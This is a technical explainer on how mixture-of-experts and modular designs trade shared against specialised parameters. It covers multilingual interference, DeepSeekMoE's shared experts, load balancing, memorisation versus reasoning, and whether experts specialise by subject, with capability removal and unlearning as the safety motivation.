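# Specialised and shared parameters in neural networks: effects on safety and capability

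## Shared and specialised parameters: the trade-off defined

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model, which predicts the next token of a text (a word or a fragment of one), typically has billions of them. Its designers can let the model use all its parameters for every task, from French grammar to virology, or they can reserve some for particular kinds of data or behaviour. Sharing parameters lets the model use in one area what it learned in another. Reserving them makes a capability easier to find, and so to delete or replace, which matters for safety when the capability is dangerous, such as knowing how to make a pathogen spread more easily. Practical designs combine the two approaches but differ in which parameters they share.

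### Parameters, neurons and experts

Training proceeds in small steps. The model predicts a batch of text, and a loss function turns its errors into a single number, lower for better predictions. Calculus then gives the gradient, which records for each parameter how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The training algorithm moves every parameter a short distance against its gradient. With $\theta$ for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size, the update is

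$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta).$$

A parameter that did not contribute to a prediction has a gradient of zero, so the training update does not change it. Every method of keeping parameters separate relies on this.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers with two main components each. Attention moves information between positions in the text. The feed-forward layer, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), then works on each token by itself. It takes in a vector $x$ that represents the token and returns

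$$y = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Each term of the sum is one neuron. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, defines a neuron as a pair of weight vectors, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the token matches the neuron's pattern. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ converts this match into an activation, which sets how much of $v_i$ the neuron adds to the output. In a dense model, every neuron runs on every token, though many activations may be close to zero.

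A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces the single feed-forward layer with many subnetworks, the experts, and adds a small learned function, the router, that picks a few of them for each token. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give the standard form. The router multiplies $x$ by a weight matrix $W_r$ to get one score $h_i$ per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

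$$h(x) = W_r x, \qquad g_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{h_j(x)}}.$$

The layer keeps only the $k$ experts with the largest weights, a set $T$, and adds up their outputs in proportion:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\, E_i(x).$$

Suppose a layer has four experts and the router scores them 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0 for some token. The softmax weights are about 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. With $k = 2$, only the first two experts run, and the output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.23 times the second's. (Some models rescale the chosen weights to sum to one.) The experts that did not run have zero gradient, so the token leaves their parameters unchanged. The router therefore determines both which experts process a token and which experts learn from it. Routers tend to send nearly all tokens to a few experts, so training usually adds load balancing, which encourages the router to spread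 tokens evenly.

The savings are large. One of the two models examined in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues, 2026) is Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each of its 48 layers has 128 experts and uses eight of them per token, so only 3.3 billion of the model's 30.5 billion parameters are active at a time. Everything outside the experts, including attention, is still used for every token. An "expert" is just a subnetwork that the router can choose, and it need not have a speciality that a person would recognise.

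### Interference, transfer and fragmentation

Take two tasks, A and B, and let one training step on A move the parameters. To a first approximation, B's loss changes by

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B.$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, B improves even though it supplied no data. This gain on one task from what the network learned on another is called transfer. If the gradients point in opposed directions, B gets worse, which is called interference. A parameter that only one of the tasks uses adds nothing to the product, since one of its two gradients is zero. Splitting all the parameters between the tasks therefore eliminates both interference and transfer. To remove only the interference, a designer has to find out which parameters cause it.

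Splitting a network's parameters too much causes fragmentation, in which one part of the network cannot use what another part has learned, or must learn it again from its own share of the data. If the parameters for chemistry are never updated on the arithmetic in financial reports, the chemistry texts must contain enough arithmetic for those parameters to learn it.

The original argument for experts was that they reduce interference. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) described a way to train many separate networks on different subsets of the training cases. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) found that such a mixture misclassified 15.1% of vowels from unfamiliar speakers, compared with 23.3% for a single network.

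A toy problem in statistics shows when sharing parameters reduces error. Two tasks each consist of estimating one number, and the true values are 1.0 and 0.8. Each task has $n$ observations, each equal to the true value plus random noise with variance 1. Separate parameters correspond to averaging each task's observations separately, which gives a mean squared error of $1/n$. A shared parameter corresponds to averaging all $2n$ observations together. This halves the variance to $1/(2n)$, but the average converges to 0.9, which is off by 0.1 for both tasks. That bias adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to each task's mean squared error, however large $n$ is.

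| Observations per task | Separate estimates | One pooled estimate | Best blend of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.058 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0105 | 0.00098 |

Sharing and separation perform equally well at 50 observations per task. In general, this break-even point is $2\sigma^2/\delta^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\delta$ is the gap between the true values, so halving the gap to 0.1 raises it to 200. Sharing works better unless data are plentiful and the tasks differ.

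The method in the last column of the table starts from the pooled average and moves part of the way towards the task's own average. At break-even, moving halfway cuts the error by a quarter compared with using either average alone. The calculation assumes that the right blend is known, which it isn't in practice, but it is a reason to expect good results from a shared core with small separate parts attached.

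The toy problem understates what sharing can do, because it has only one shared number, which cannot equal both 1.0 and 0.8. A large shared network has room to represent both values and to learn when each applies. Interference in real networks therefore depends on capacity as well as data, and the clearest measurements of this come from multilingual models.

### The curse of multilinguality

Models perform better on languages with little text when they are also trained on languages such as English or Spanish. In 2020 Alexis Conneau and colleagues reported that, in a model of fixed size, adding languages helps up to a point and then lowers performance on the languages the model already covers. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that each language needs some parameters of its own however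 many it shares, so a model with enough languages runs out of parameters.

X-MOD, introduced in *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers* (Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022), is the best-known attempt to lift the curse by giving each language some parameters of its own. It shares 270 million parameters across all languages and adds a small module for each language to every layer, about 7 million parameters per language in total. Text in Swahili passes through only the shared weights and the Swahili modules. The comparison model had the same architecture but one set of modules for all languages. The researchers raised the number of languages from 13 to 60 and trained for longer, so that each original language still got as many examples as before. The fully shared model got worse, while X-MOD held steady or improved slightly. At 60 languages, X-MOD scored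 62.8 on recognising names in text, against 58.8 for the shared model, and 73.5 against 72.5 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The gap was widest for some of the smaller languages (73.4 against 57.2 for Swahili names), though the shared model was slightly ahead on Tamil names.

Two details of the X-MOD experiments fit the toy problem. First, with only 13 languages and a short training run, the shared model had a slight edge, which nearly disappeared when training was doubled. Separate parts need enough data before they help. Second, when Pfeiffer and colleagues trained a fully shared model and added language-specific parameters afterwards, the additions did not repair the damage from sharing, and the results depended on the quality of the shared model.

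However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of separating parameters, and part of the gain may come from X-MOD's greater capacity. Its sixty sets of modules add about 420 million parameters, making it more than twice the size of the model it was compared with, although both did the same amount of computation per token.

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) used 774 training runs to measure the trade-off between the number of languages a model covers and its capacity. One series tested how efficiently a model trained equally on two languages reaches the same loss as a monolingual model, with negative scores indicating interference. Pairs of languages with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39, so languages usually interfered with each other, but less so when they were similar. English was among the five most helpful partners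 for 19 of 30 languages. Help was often one-sided, and across all pairs, how much language A helped B had almost no correlation with how much B helped A.

For models of many languages, Longpre and colleagues fitted the loss on each language as

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the training tokens per language, and $L_\infty$ the loss that no amount of either removes. The fit gave $\phi = 0.11$ and $\psi = -0.04$. A positive $\phi$ means that every added language uses up capacity, which is interference. A negative $\psi$ means that each language needs less data of its own when others are present, which is transfer. To cover four times as many languages with no loss of quality, a developer needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens, or 32% fewer tokens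 per language. Multiplied together, these come to 3.84 times the computation. Training four separate models of the original kind would take four times the computation, so sharing saves very little there. It saves a great deal of storage (1.4 times the parameters instead of four times) and of scarce text.

Some studies find little or no curse of multilinguality. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages while keeping English at 40 billion tokens. With the other languages in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. With rare languages sampled more heavily, it rose from 2.675 to 2.707 over the same range, still a small change. Longpre and colleagues had sampled all languages equally, which probably explains much of the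 disagreement, because a language with few tokens causes few updates and cannot interfere much. Model size also matters. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) studied training on specific tasks after pretraining and found that more languages generally helped or did no harm. Clear degradation appeared only in the smallest model, at 0.6 billion parameters, on one of two tasks.

Adding experts increases a model's capacity without a matching rise in computation. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether this weakens the curse in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*. They trained 64 configurations with 1 to 32 experts, using one expert for each token, and compared the loss on the same 12 languages in models trained on 12 and on 200 languages, with equal training tokens per language. The wider coverage raised the loss by 0.0796 in dense models and by 0.0135 in models with 32 experts.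 That increase is 83% smaller, although repeat runs at one model size gave reductions between 66% and 84%. In the largest models, training on 200 languages at first lowered the loss on the original 12 and only later raised it, as one would expect if the benefits of sharing outweigh its harms while data are scarce. With 32 experts, this reversal occurred at about 2.7 times the computation.

No one assigned these experts to languages, and they too increase the total parameter count, so the result is better evidence for extra capacity with learned routing than for strict separation. Averages can also hide declines in individual languages. Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 languages to 200 and trained it until the mean loss on the original 50 had recovered, but the model still did worse on 32 of those 50 than before.

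### Three things called specialisation

People who call part of a network specialised may mean that certain inputs reach it, that it computes something particular, or that a certain task depends on it. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

It is easiest to measure which inputs reach a part, since this only takes counting. Bar Joseph and colleagues counted which experts received Hebrew and English tokens, and found that the Hebrew tokens were concentrated in a small set of experts in the final layers. After further training on a balanced mixture of the two languages, more of the Hebrew tokens went to experts that also received English. These counts only record where tokens go. An expert could receive most of the Hebrew tokens even if other experts in its layer could process them equally well.

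It is harder to establish what a part computes, and parts that are wired separately may still do the same work. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a network from two halves of 100 neurons and showed each half a different handwritten digit. They trained the network to report one of the two digits, depending on whether the digits were odd or even, a task that required the halves to exchange only one bit. Yet on two of three measures, each half began to specialise in its own digit only when fewer than about 1% of the possible connections between the halves remained. With even a moderate number of connections, the functions of the two halves became entangled.

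Ablation is a causal test of whether a model needs a part, in which researchers switch the part off and see what the model can no longer do. The most convincing result is a double dissociation, a standard borrowed from neuroscience, in which removing one part harms task A but not task B, and removing another harms B but not A. Harm to task A alone is weaker evidence, because A may simply be more fragile than B. A null result is also ambiguous, since a second copy of the ability may exist elsewhere in the model.

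Ablation can also reveal separation between tasks that is not visible in individual neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied small recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks. In one type of network, most neurons responded to both of the tasks being compared, and deleting the more selective neurons gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00. The researchers then looked for directions in the network's activity, each a weighted combination of many neurons, and deleted those. The score rose to 0.37 with a pure rotation of the axes and to 0.47 with a less restricted transformation. This kind of separation is useful for control but harder to act on, because a block of weights is simpler to delete or withhold than a direction spread over all of them.

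### What makes a capability controllable

For safety, specialisation is a means to control. A capability is controllable to the extent that developers can do four things with it:

- locate it, by naming parameters whose ablation takes it away;
- remove it without collateral harm to other capabilities;
- keep it from returning when someone fine-tunes the model, that is, trains it a little further on new data;
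- update it alone, leaving the rest of the model's behaviour as it was.

Measuring removal takes two sets of data. The forget data contain the knowledge to be removed, and the retain data cover everything the model should keep. The forget loss and the retain loss are the model's prediction losses on each set. A clean removal raises the forget loss and barely changes the retain loss. To test whether the removal resists fine-tuning, a tester trains the altered model on a small amount of forget data and measures how fast the forget loss falls. A sensible baseline is how fast a model that never saw the forget data learns from the same training. If the altered model recovers much faster, the knowledge was suppressed and is still in the weights.

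Data filtering removes unwanted material before training, so the resulting model can serve as a baseline for comparison. Someone has to identify that material among trillions of tokens, and producing versions of the model with and without the knowledge requires training twice.

Post-hoc unlearning starts from a finished model and changes it so that it loses the chosen knowledge. A simple version trains the model to minimise

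$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{forget}}(\theta),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how hard to push. The arithmetic of interference applies to it with the sign reversed. A step that raises the forget loss also raises the retain loss wherever the two gradients point the same way, which is wherever learning one body of knowledge would have helped with the other. The overlap that made sharing worthwhile in training is what makes removal expensive. Capabilities in this position are entangled: they rely on the same knowledge or parameters, and removing one harms the other. Gradient routing, which lets each kind of training data update only chosen parameters, tries to limit the overlap before it forms.

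An adapter is a small set of weights that developers add to a trained model and train while the original weights stay frozen, which keeps new learning separate from old. In LoRA, the common low-rank form, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this adds 131,072 new weights to the 16.8 million old ones. Adapters do well on updating because developers can train, swap or delete one without touching the base model. X-MOD's modules work the same way once pretraining is over. Pfeiffer and colleagues added new languages to a finished model by training new modules and embeddings with everything else frozen, and reached accuracy on a par with languages present from the start. But deleting an adapter restores the base model exactly, so it doesn't remove any dangerous knowledge that the base model picked up in pretraining.

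## DeepSeekMoE: shared experts alongside many small specialists

Early MoE language models typically had 8 or 16 large experts in each layer and sent each token to one or two of them. In January 2024, *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, proposed splitting the experts into many smaller ones and setting aside a few for every token to use. The design was meant to fix two problems. With so few experts, each one receives tokens on unrelated subjects and has to store unrelated knowledge in the same weights, which makes interference more likely. The paper calls this knowledge hybridity. Tokens on different subjects also need some of the same knowledge, so several experts each learn their own copy of it. The paper calls this knowledge redundancy, and it is a mild form of fragmentation.

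### Small experts and a shared one

To reduce hybridity, Dai and colleagues split each expert into $m$ smaller ones by dividing its neurons, and had the router choose $m$ times as many. The layer keeps the same number of parameters and does the same computation per token, but the router has far more combinations to choose from. Choosing 2 of 16 experts gives 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 of 64 gives 4,426,165,368. A token in a French chemistry text could then use one small expert for French and another for chemistry, where the older design needed a large expert that covered both.

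To reduce redundancy, they reserved $K_s$ experts as shared experts, which process every token whatever the router decides. The output of the layer becomes

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{K_s} E_i(x) + \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\, E_i(x),$$

where $T$ now contains only routed experts. The router picks $K_s$ fewer of them, which keeps the computation constant. The main test model had one shared expert and chose 7 of 63 routed ones, which still leaves 553,270,671 combinations. Samyam Rajbhandari and colleagues had already used a shared expert in 2022, for engineering reasons.

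Dai and colleagues trained this 2-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and compared it with several others trained on the same data. GShard is an older design that sends each token to 2 of 16 full-sized experts. "GShard ×1.5" has experts 1.5 times as large, and "Dense ×16" runs 16 full-sized experts on every token, as a dense model would. The Pile is a standard collection of test text, and TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions.

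| Model | Operations per 2K tokens (trillions) | Loss on the Pile | TriviaQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense model | 2.9 | 2.060 | 4.9 |
| GShard | 4.3 | 1.867 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 4.3 | 1.808 | 16.6 |
| GShard ×1.5 | 5.8 | 1.808 | 15.7 |
| Dense ×16 | 24.6 | 1.806 | 16.5 |

DeepSeekMoE nearly matched the performance of Dense ×16 with less than a fifth of the computation. Dai and colleagues regard Dense ×16 as the upper limit for an MoE of this size. Both changes contributed, since adding a shared expert to GShard improved most of its benchmark scores, and splitting the experts into halves and then quarters improved overall performance each time.

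In another ablation, the researchers switched off the trained model's shared expert and let the router choose an eighth routed expert instead, so that computation stayed the same. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, well above the 2.060 of a dense model with a tenth of the parameters. They concluded that the shared expert holds fundamental knowledge that the routed experts lack.

That may be right, but the swap is weak evidence that an MoE needs a shared expert. The formula adds the shared expert's output at full strength, whereas the routed experts' weights sum to at most one, so the eighth-ranked expert cannot have a weight above 1/8. The routed experts had also trained alongside the shared one from the start, so they never had to do its work. A model trained without a shared expert would have had to store the common knowledge elsewhere. Changing the number of shared experts also made little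 difference. Models trained with one, two and four shared experts, and the same total number of experts, had losses of 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811.

A test on the routed experts is more relevant to deleting knowledge. Dai and colleagues blocked each token's highest-scoring routed experts and made the router choose from the rest. The loss rose more in DeepSeekMoE than in GShard ×1.5, although the two models had started with the same loss. DeepSeekMoE's remaining experts were worse at replacing the missing ones. This matters because deleting an expert deletes a capability only if the other experts can't replace it. However, the shared expert makes deletion harder. Anything it has learned about a dangerous subject remains after routed experts are removed, and removing the shared expert damages the whole model.

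### The mixed evidence on shared experts

In experiments that train each variant separately, shared experts have small effects. *MoE-ViE* (2026) compared image and video encoders with 32 experts, of which none, one, two or four were shared. Compared with having no shared experts, having one raised all eleven reported scores by 0.1 to 2.0 points, but having four lowered four of the scores. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) trained small MoEs to imitate one layer of a 70-million-parameter language model. The MoEs failed to reproduce 2.97% of the variation in the layer's output with no shared neurons, and 2.28% with half the neurons shared. In *Chain-of-Experts* (2025), a shared expert helped on a test of everyday physical reasoning and made little difference on two other benchmarks. The experiments in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) support merging all the shared parameters into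 a single expert.

The case against shared experts is based on their dominance, which Dai and colleagues counted as an advantage. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found in three model checkpoints that ablating a shared expert raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) far more than ablating a routed one. The shared experts supply most of a layer's output, so choosing different routed experts changes it only slightly, and the router explores less during training as a result.

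Leading open models of 2025 differ on whether to include shared experts. According to the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, sends each token to 8 of 384 routed experts, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b sends each to 4 of 128. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 also have one shared expert each, whereas gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3 have none. The models probably differ because shared experts have only a small effect. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) left them out because earlier results were mixed or negative and their own preliminary tests showed no meaningful difference at equal computation.

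### How load balancing can prevent specialisation

Designers add load balancing for two reasons. An expert that the router favours early gets more training, improves, and attracts still more tokens, until the others are barely used. And when experts sit on different processors, an overloaded expert keeps the rest waiting. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), which brought MoE layers to large language models, already included a penalty for uneven loads. The usual penalty today is

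$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ the fraction of tokens sent to expert $i$, and $P_i$ the average softmax weight that the router gives it. Training adds a small multiple of this penalty to the prediction loss. Since $f_i$ is a count and has no gradient, the penalty works through $P_i$, lowering the router's scores most for the experts that are used most.

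The effect depends on which tokens go into the average. Suppose a layer has four experts and uses one per token, and its router sends code to experts 1 and 2 and poetry to experts 3 and 4. Assume for simplicity that $P_i$ equals $f_i$. In a batch with equal amounts of code and poetry, each expert receives a quarter of the tokens, and the penalty is $4 \times 4 \times (1/4)^2 = 1$, its value under perfect balance. In a batch of code alone, experts 1 and 2 each receive half the tokens, and the penalty is $4 \times 2 \times (1/2)^2 = 2$. The router can reduce it only by sending some of the code to the poetry experts.

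Large training runs often created this situation accidentally. They divide each batch among many processors, so each handles a micro-batch of a few sequences, often from a single source. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, pointed out that most open-source training software calculated the penalty within each micro-batch and then averaged the results. The researchers instead counted expert use over the whole batch, which only requires the processors to exchange one number per expert. In the table, each arrow runs from the narrow scope to the wide one. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

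| Total and active parameters | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B, 0.6B | 120B | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 41.6 → 43.5 | 13.6 → 15.3 |
| 3.4B, 0.6B | 400B | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 49.0 → 49.8 | 21.3 → 25.4 |
| 15B, 2.5B | 400B | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 60.0 → 60.8 | 48.1 → 54.3 |
| 43B, 6.6B | 120B | 8 → 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 | 55.0 → 57.3 | 42.1 → 46.3 |

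A larger batch also gives a less noisy estimate of the load, which alone could have produced the gain. Qiu and colleagues tested this by calculating the penalty from a random sample of the whole batch, with only as many tokens as a micro-batch. This gave a perplexity of 8.041, almost the same as the 8.038 from the full batch, so the gain came from the variety of the text. Weakening the penalty while still calculating it within each micro-batch recovered little of the gain (8.154 at best).

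Wide balancing also let experts specialise by subject, in the sense that they received different kinds of tokens. With narrow balancing, no expert's selection frequency on code or mathematics exceeded 0.15, while with wide balancing many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Routing patterns form early. A model that switched to wide balancing after 10% of its training ended at a perplexity of 7.283, compared with 7.199 for one that used it throughout and 7.383 for one that never did. Wide balancing made each training step of the largest model 5.8% slower, mostly because it left the load within each micro-batch uneven. Adding back a very weak narrow penalty reduced the slowdown to 2.6%. EMO, a design that groups experts by document, also relies on balancing over many documents.

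Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) confirmed the result in *MoE Routing Testbed*, using a data mixture in which the right specialisation is known in advance. They trained small models on Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts, using 32 experts, four active per token, in 98 configurations. The number of sequences balanced together mattered much more than which of four balancing methods they used. They also trained models of 9.6 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary training data, and these improved as the number of sequences balanced together grew from 4 to 64. All the models used their experts about equally evenly, and the largest gains came on specialised text such as mathematics. Some systems limit how many tokens an expert may accept and skip the excess. In the small models, such limits prevented specialisation even when many sequences were balanced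 together.

Falke and colleagues also tested complete separation by giving each language its own four experts. Sending every token to its language's experts gave a higher loss than letting the router learn its own assignments. The loss was lowest when they assigned only the half of the tokens most clearly tied to one language and let the router place the rest, including digits, punctuation and names. As in the toy problem of section 1, combining sharing and separation worked better than either extreme.

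### What extra experts add: memory more than reasoning

Dai and colleagues also built a larger DeepSeekMoE with 16.4 billion parameters (2.8 billion active) and compared it with a dense model of 6.9 billion parameters trained on the same 2 trillion tokens. The MoE used about 40% of the dense model's computation. It was clearly better at recalling facts (64.8 against 59.7 on TriviaQA) and slightly better at school mathematics (18.8 against 17.4 on GSM8K), but worse on multiple-choice exams (45.0 against 48.2 on MMLU). The two models differ in both total and active parameters, so the comparison cannot show which kind of parameter each skill needs.

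Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, set out to separate the two. Their theory covers transformers with a single layer. For memorisation, the model must reproduce arbitrary yes-or-no labels for $n$ random sequences. There are $2^n$ possible sets of labels, and a model can represent only as many of them as its parameters have distinct settings, so a dense model needs on the order of $n$ parameters, all of them active. An MoE can divide the sequences among $K$ experts. If $m$ is the width of the network (the length of the vector representing each token), it then needs roughly

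$$\frac{n}{K} + Km$$

active parameters, where the first term is for the chosen expert and the second for the router. The sum is smallest at $K = \sqrt{n/m}$. For a million sequences and a width of 100, that means 100 experts and about 20,000 active parameters instead of about a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The total number of parameters still grows in proportion to $n$. Experts therefore save computation on memorisation, but they do not save storage.

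To study reasoning, Jelassi and colleagues used a graph problem that asks whether a path of exactly two steps connects two points. Attention has to compress the relevant edges into one vector before the feed-forward layer processes them. If the vector is too narrow to hold them, adding experts cannot restore the lost information. A dense model as wide as the number of points in the graph can solve the problem. An MoE with the same total number of parameters spread over $K$ experts is narrower by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, and it becomes too narrow once $K$ exceeds roughly the square of the logarithm of the input length. The proof does not extend to deeper networks, which can work through a problem in several steps.

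Their experiments with 12-layer models fit the theory. One task was to memorise phone books of 100,000 to 3 million invented names and numbers. The size of the largest book a model could recall with 90% accuracy depended on the model's total parameters, and an MoE with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model ten times that size. The other task was to find the shortest path in new graphs of 50 points, after training on a million examples. Accuracy on this task rose with the number of active parameters, and going from 8 experts to 64 helped little.

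Jelassi and colleagues then trained 20-layer language models on about 65 billion tokens of either general text or mathematics. MoEs matched dense models with the same total number of parameters on world knowledge, but did worse on commonsense and mathematics benchmarks. This comparison puts MoEs at a disadvantage, because a dense model with as many total parameters does far more computation per token. At equal perplexity, MoEs were better on world knowledge and about equal on reasoning. Extra experts improved reasoning much less than recall in these experiments, though they did not damage it. Among the larger models, MoEs also had a wider gap than dense models between their accuracy on mathematics problems from the training data and on new ones, which suggests that they had memorised more of their training data.

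Nakamura and colleagues found that extra experts can make reasoning worse. They trained 16-layer models on 125 billion tokens, varying the width (512 to 2,048), the number of experts per layer (8 to 256) and the number active per token (2 to 16). As they added experts, training loss kept falling and scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, kept rising. But scores on GSM8K, a mathematics test, rose and then fell, peaking at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for this amount of data. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, models with more active experts scored better on reasoning. When computation per token was low, adding inactive experts still improved mathematics scores, but when it was higher, denser models did better.

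Their explanation is that adding experts leaves each one with too little data, which is fragmentation as section 1 defined it. With 8 experts and 2 active, each expert receives about 31 billion of the 125 billion tokens on average. With 256 experts, each receives about 1 billion. That is enough to store facts, but a method of reasoning has to work on many kinds of problem, and an expert that sees few examples may not learn it.

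After pretraining, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and majority voting over 128 answers both raised every model's scores, but performance still declined beyond a certain number of experts. The same pattern appeared in code generation, and it persisted when the researchers removed GSM8K problems and their imitations from the training data. However, all the main experiments used the same amount of data, and Nakamura and colleagues expect that more data could shift the optimum towards more experts, even for reasoning. The finding concerns how best to divide a budget and does not limit what MoEs can do, since flagship models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are MoEs.

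The boundary between memory and reasoning is also less clear than the two studies suggest. Nakamura and colleagues count HellaSwag as a memorisation task, while Jelassi and colleagues include it among the commonsense tasks they treat as reasoning. The evidence is strongest for factual questions, which clearly test memory, and multi-step mathematics, which clearly tests reasoning.

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) supports this. It compared dense models with MoEs at 80 million to 1 billion active parameters and found that MoEs overfit more when training repeats the same data. According to the survey of MoE architectures, Kimi K2's developers reported gains from adding experts while keeping the number of active parameters fixed. That is compatible with the results of Nakamura and colleagues, whose training loss also kept improving after mathematics scores had begun to fall.

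Extra experts have a further drawback when memory is limited. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) found that performance falls as the number of experts $n$ rises, if the total number of parameters and the fraction of experts active per token stay fixed. In a model of width $d$, attention has about $4d^2$ weights per layer and the experts together have $3nd^2/g$, where a larger $g$ means smaller experts. Suppose $g$ is 4 and one expert in eight is active. With 16 experts, attention makes up 25% of the weights in a layer, and 34% of all the weights are active. With 128 experts, those shares fall to 4% and 16%. For a fixed amount of memory, adding specialists therefore leaves less room for the weights that every token shares.

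## What experts in trained models specialise in

In an ordinary MoE, nobody assigns subjects to experts, and whatever specialities they have emerge in training. Several groups looked for these specialities in released models in 2026. They disagree about what experts do, but none of them found the general pattern that the word "expert" suggests, with one expert per subject. If models did follow that pattern, a developer could remove virology by deleting the virology expert.

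### The same experts for every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, tested three models on the exam questions of MMLU, whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains, such as chemistry, humanities, and business and law. For each question they recorded the router's weights in every layer, normally at the last token only. Averaging these weights over a domain's questions gave a ranking of the experts for that domain. In a model that uses $k$ experts per token, the top $k$ in the ranking form the domain's expert set. The researchers compared the sets $A$ and $B$ of two domains by their Jaccard similarity,

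$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of eight that have seven experts in common score 7/9, or 0.78. Two random sets of eight out of 64 have one expert in common on average, and score about 0.07.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token | Shared experts | Mean similarity | Lowest similarity |
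|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

A mean of 0.87 implies that two domains typically had all or all but one of their top experts in common. The routed experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite overlapped as much as those in the other two models, even though it has two shared experts per layer, which should leave the routed experts free to specialise.

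Within each layer, the researchers then looked for experts that ranked in the top $k$ for more than 80% of the domains, and kept those that best combined a high rank with a steady one. This group, which they call a standing committee, had one to five members and took between 14% and 70.5% of the layer's routing weight. Question words such as "which" and "suppose", and common words such as "the", went to committee members across domains. Chemical symbols and financial jargon were scattered over many other experts.

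Reading the router at the last token probably inflates the overlap between subjects, because multiple-choice prompts tend to end in the same way whatever their subject. A committee that took most of the weight on all tokens would also be hard to reconcile with load balancing. A second test, on web text in ten languages, suggests that which experts dominate depends on the kind of text, even if it hardly depends on the subject of an exam question. DeepSeek-V2-Lite again had small committees, of one to four experts, but in six of the 14 layers reported they had no member in common with the committee for MMLU.

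Wang, Xu and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-V2-Lite needs its committees by masking them in one layer at a time. The share of correct answers on MMLU fell from 39% to between 3% and 19%, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to at least 33%. In layer 10, where the committee is a single expert, masking it cut correct answers to 9%. These results are poor evidence that the model lost knowledge, though. In the worst case it answered 62% of the questions and got only 5% of those right, while guessing among four options would get 25% right. A model that had only lost the facts would do about as well as guessing, so the masking probably damaged its ability to answer in the expected form. The researchers acknowledge that they did not mask random experts for comparison.

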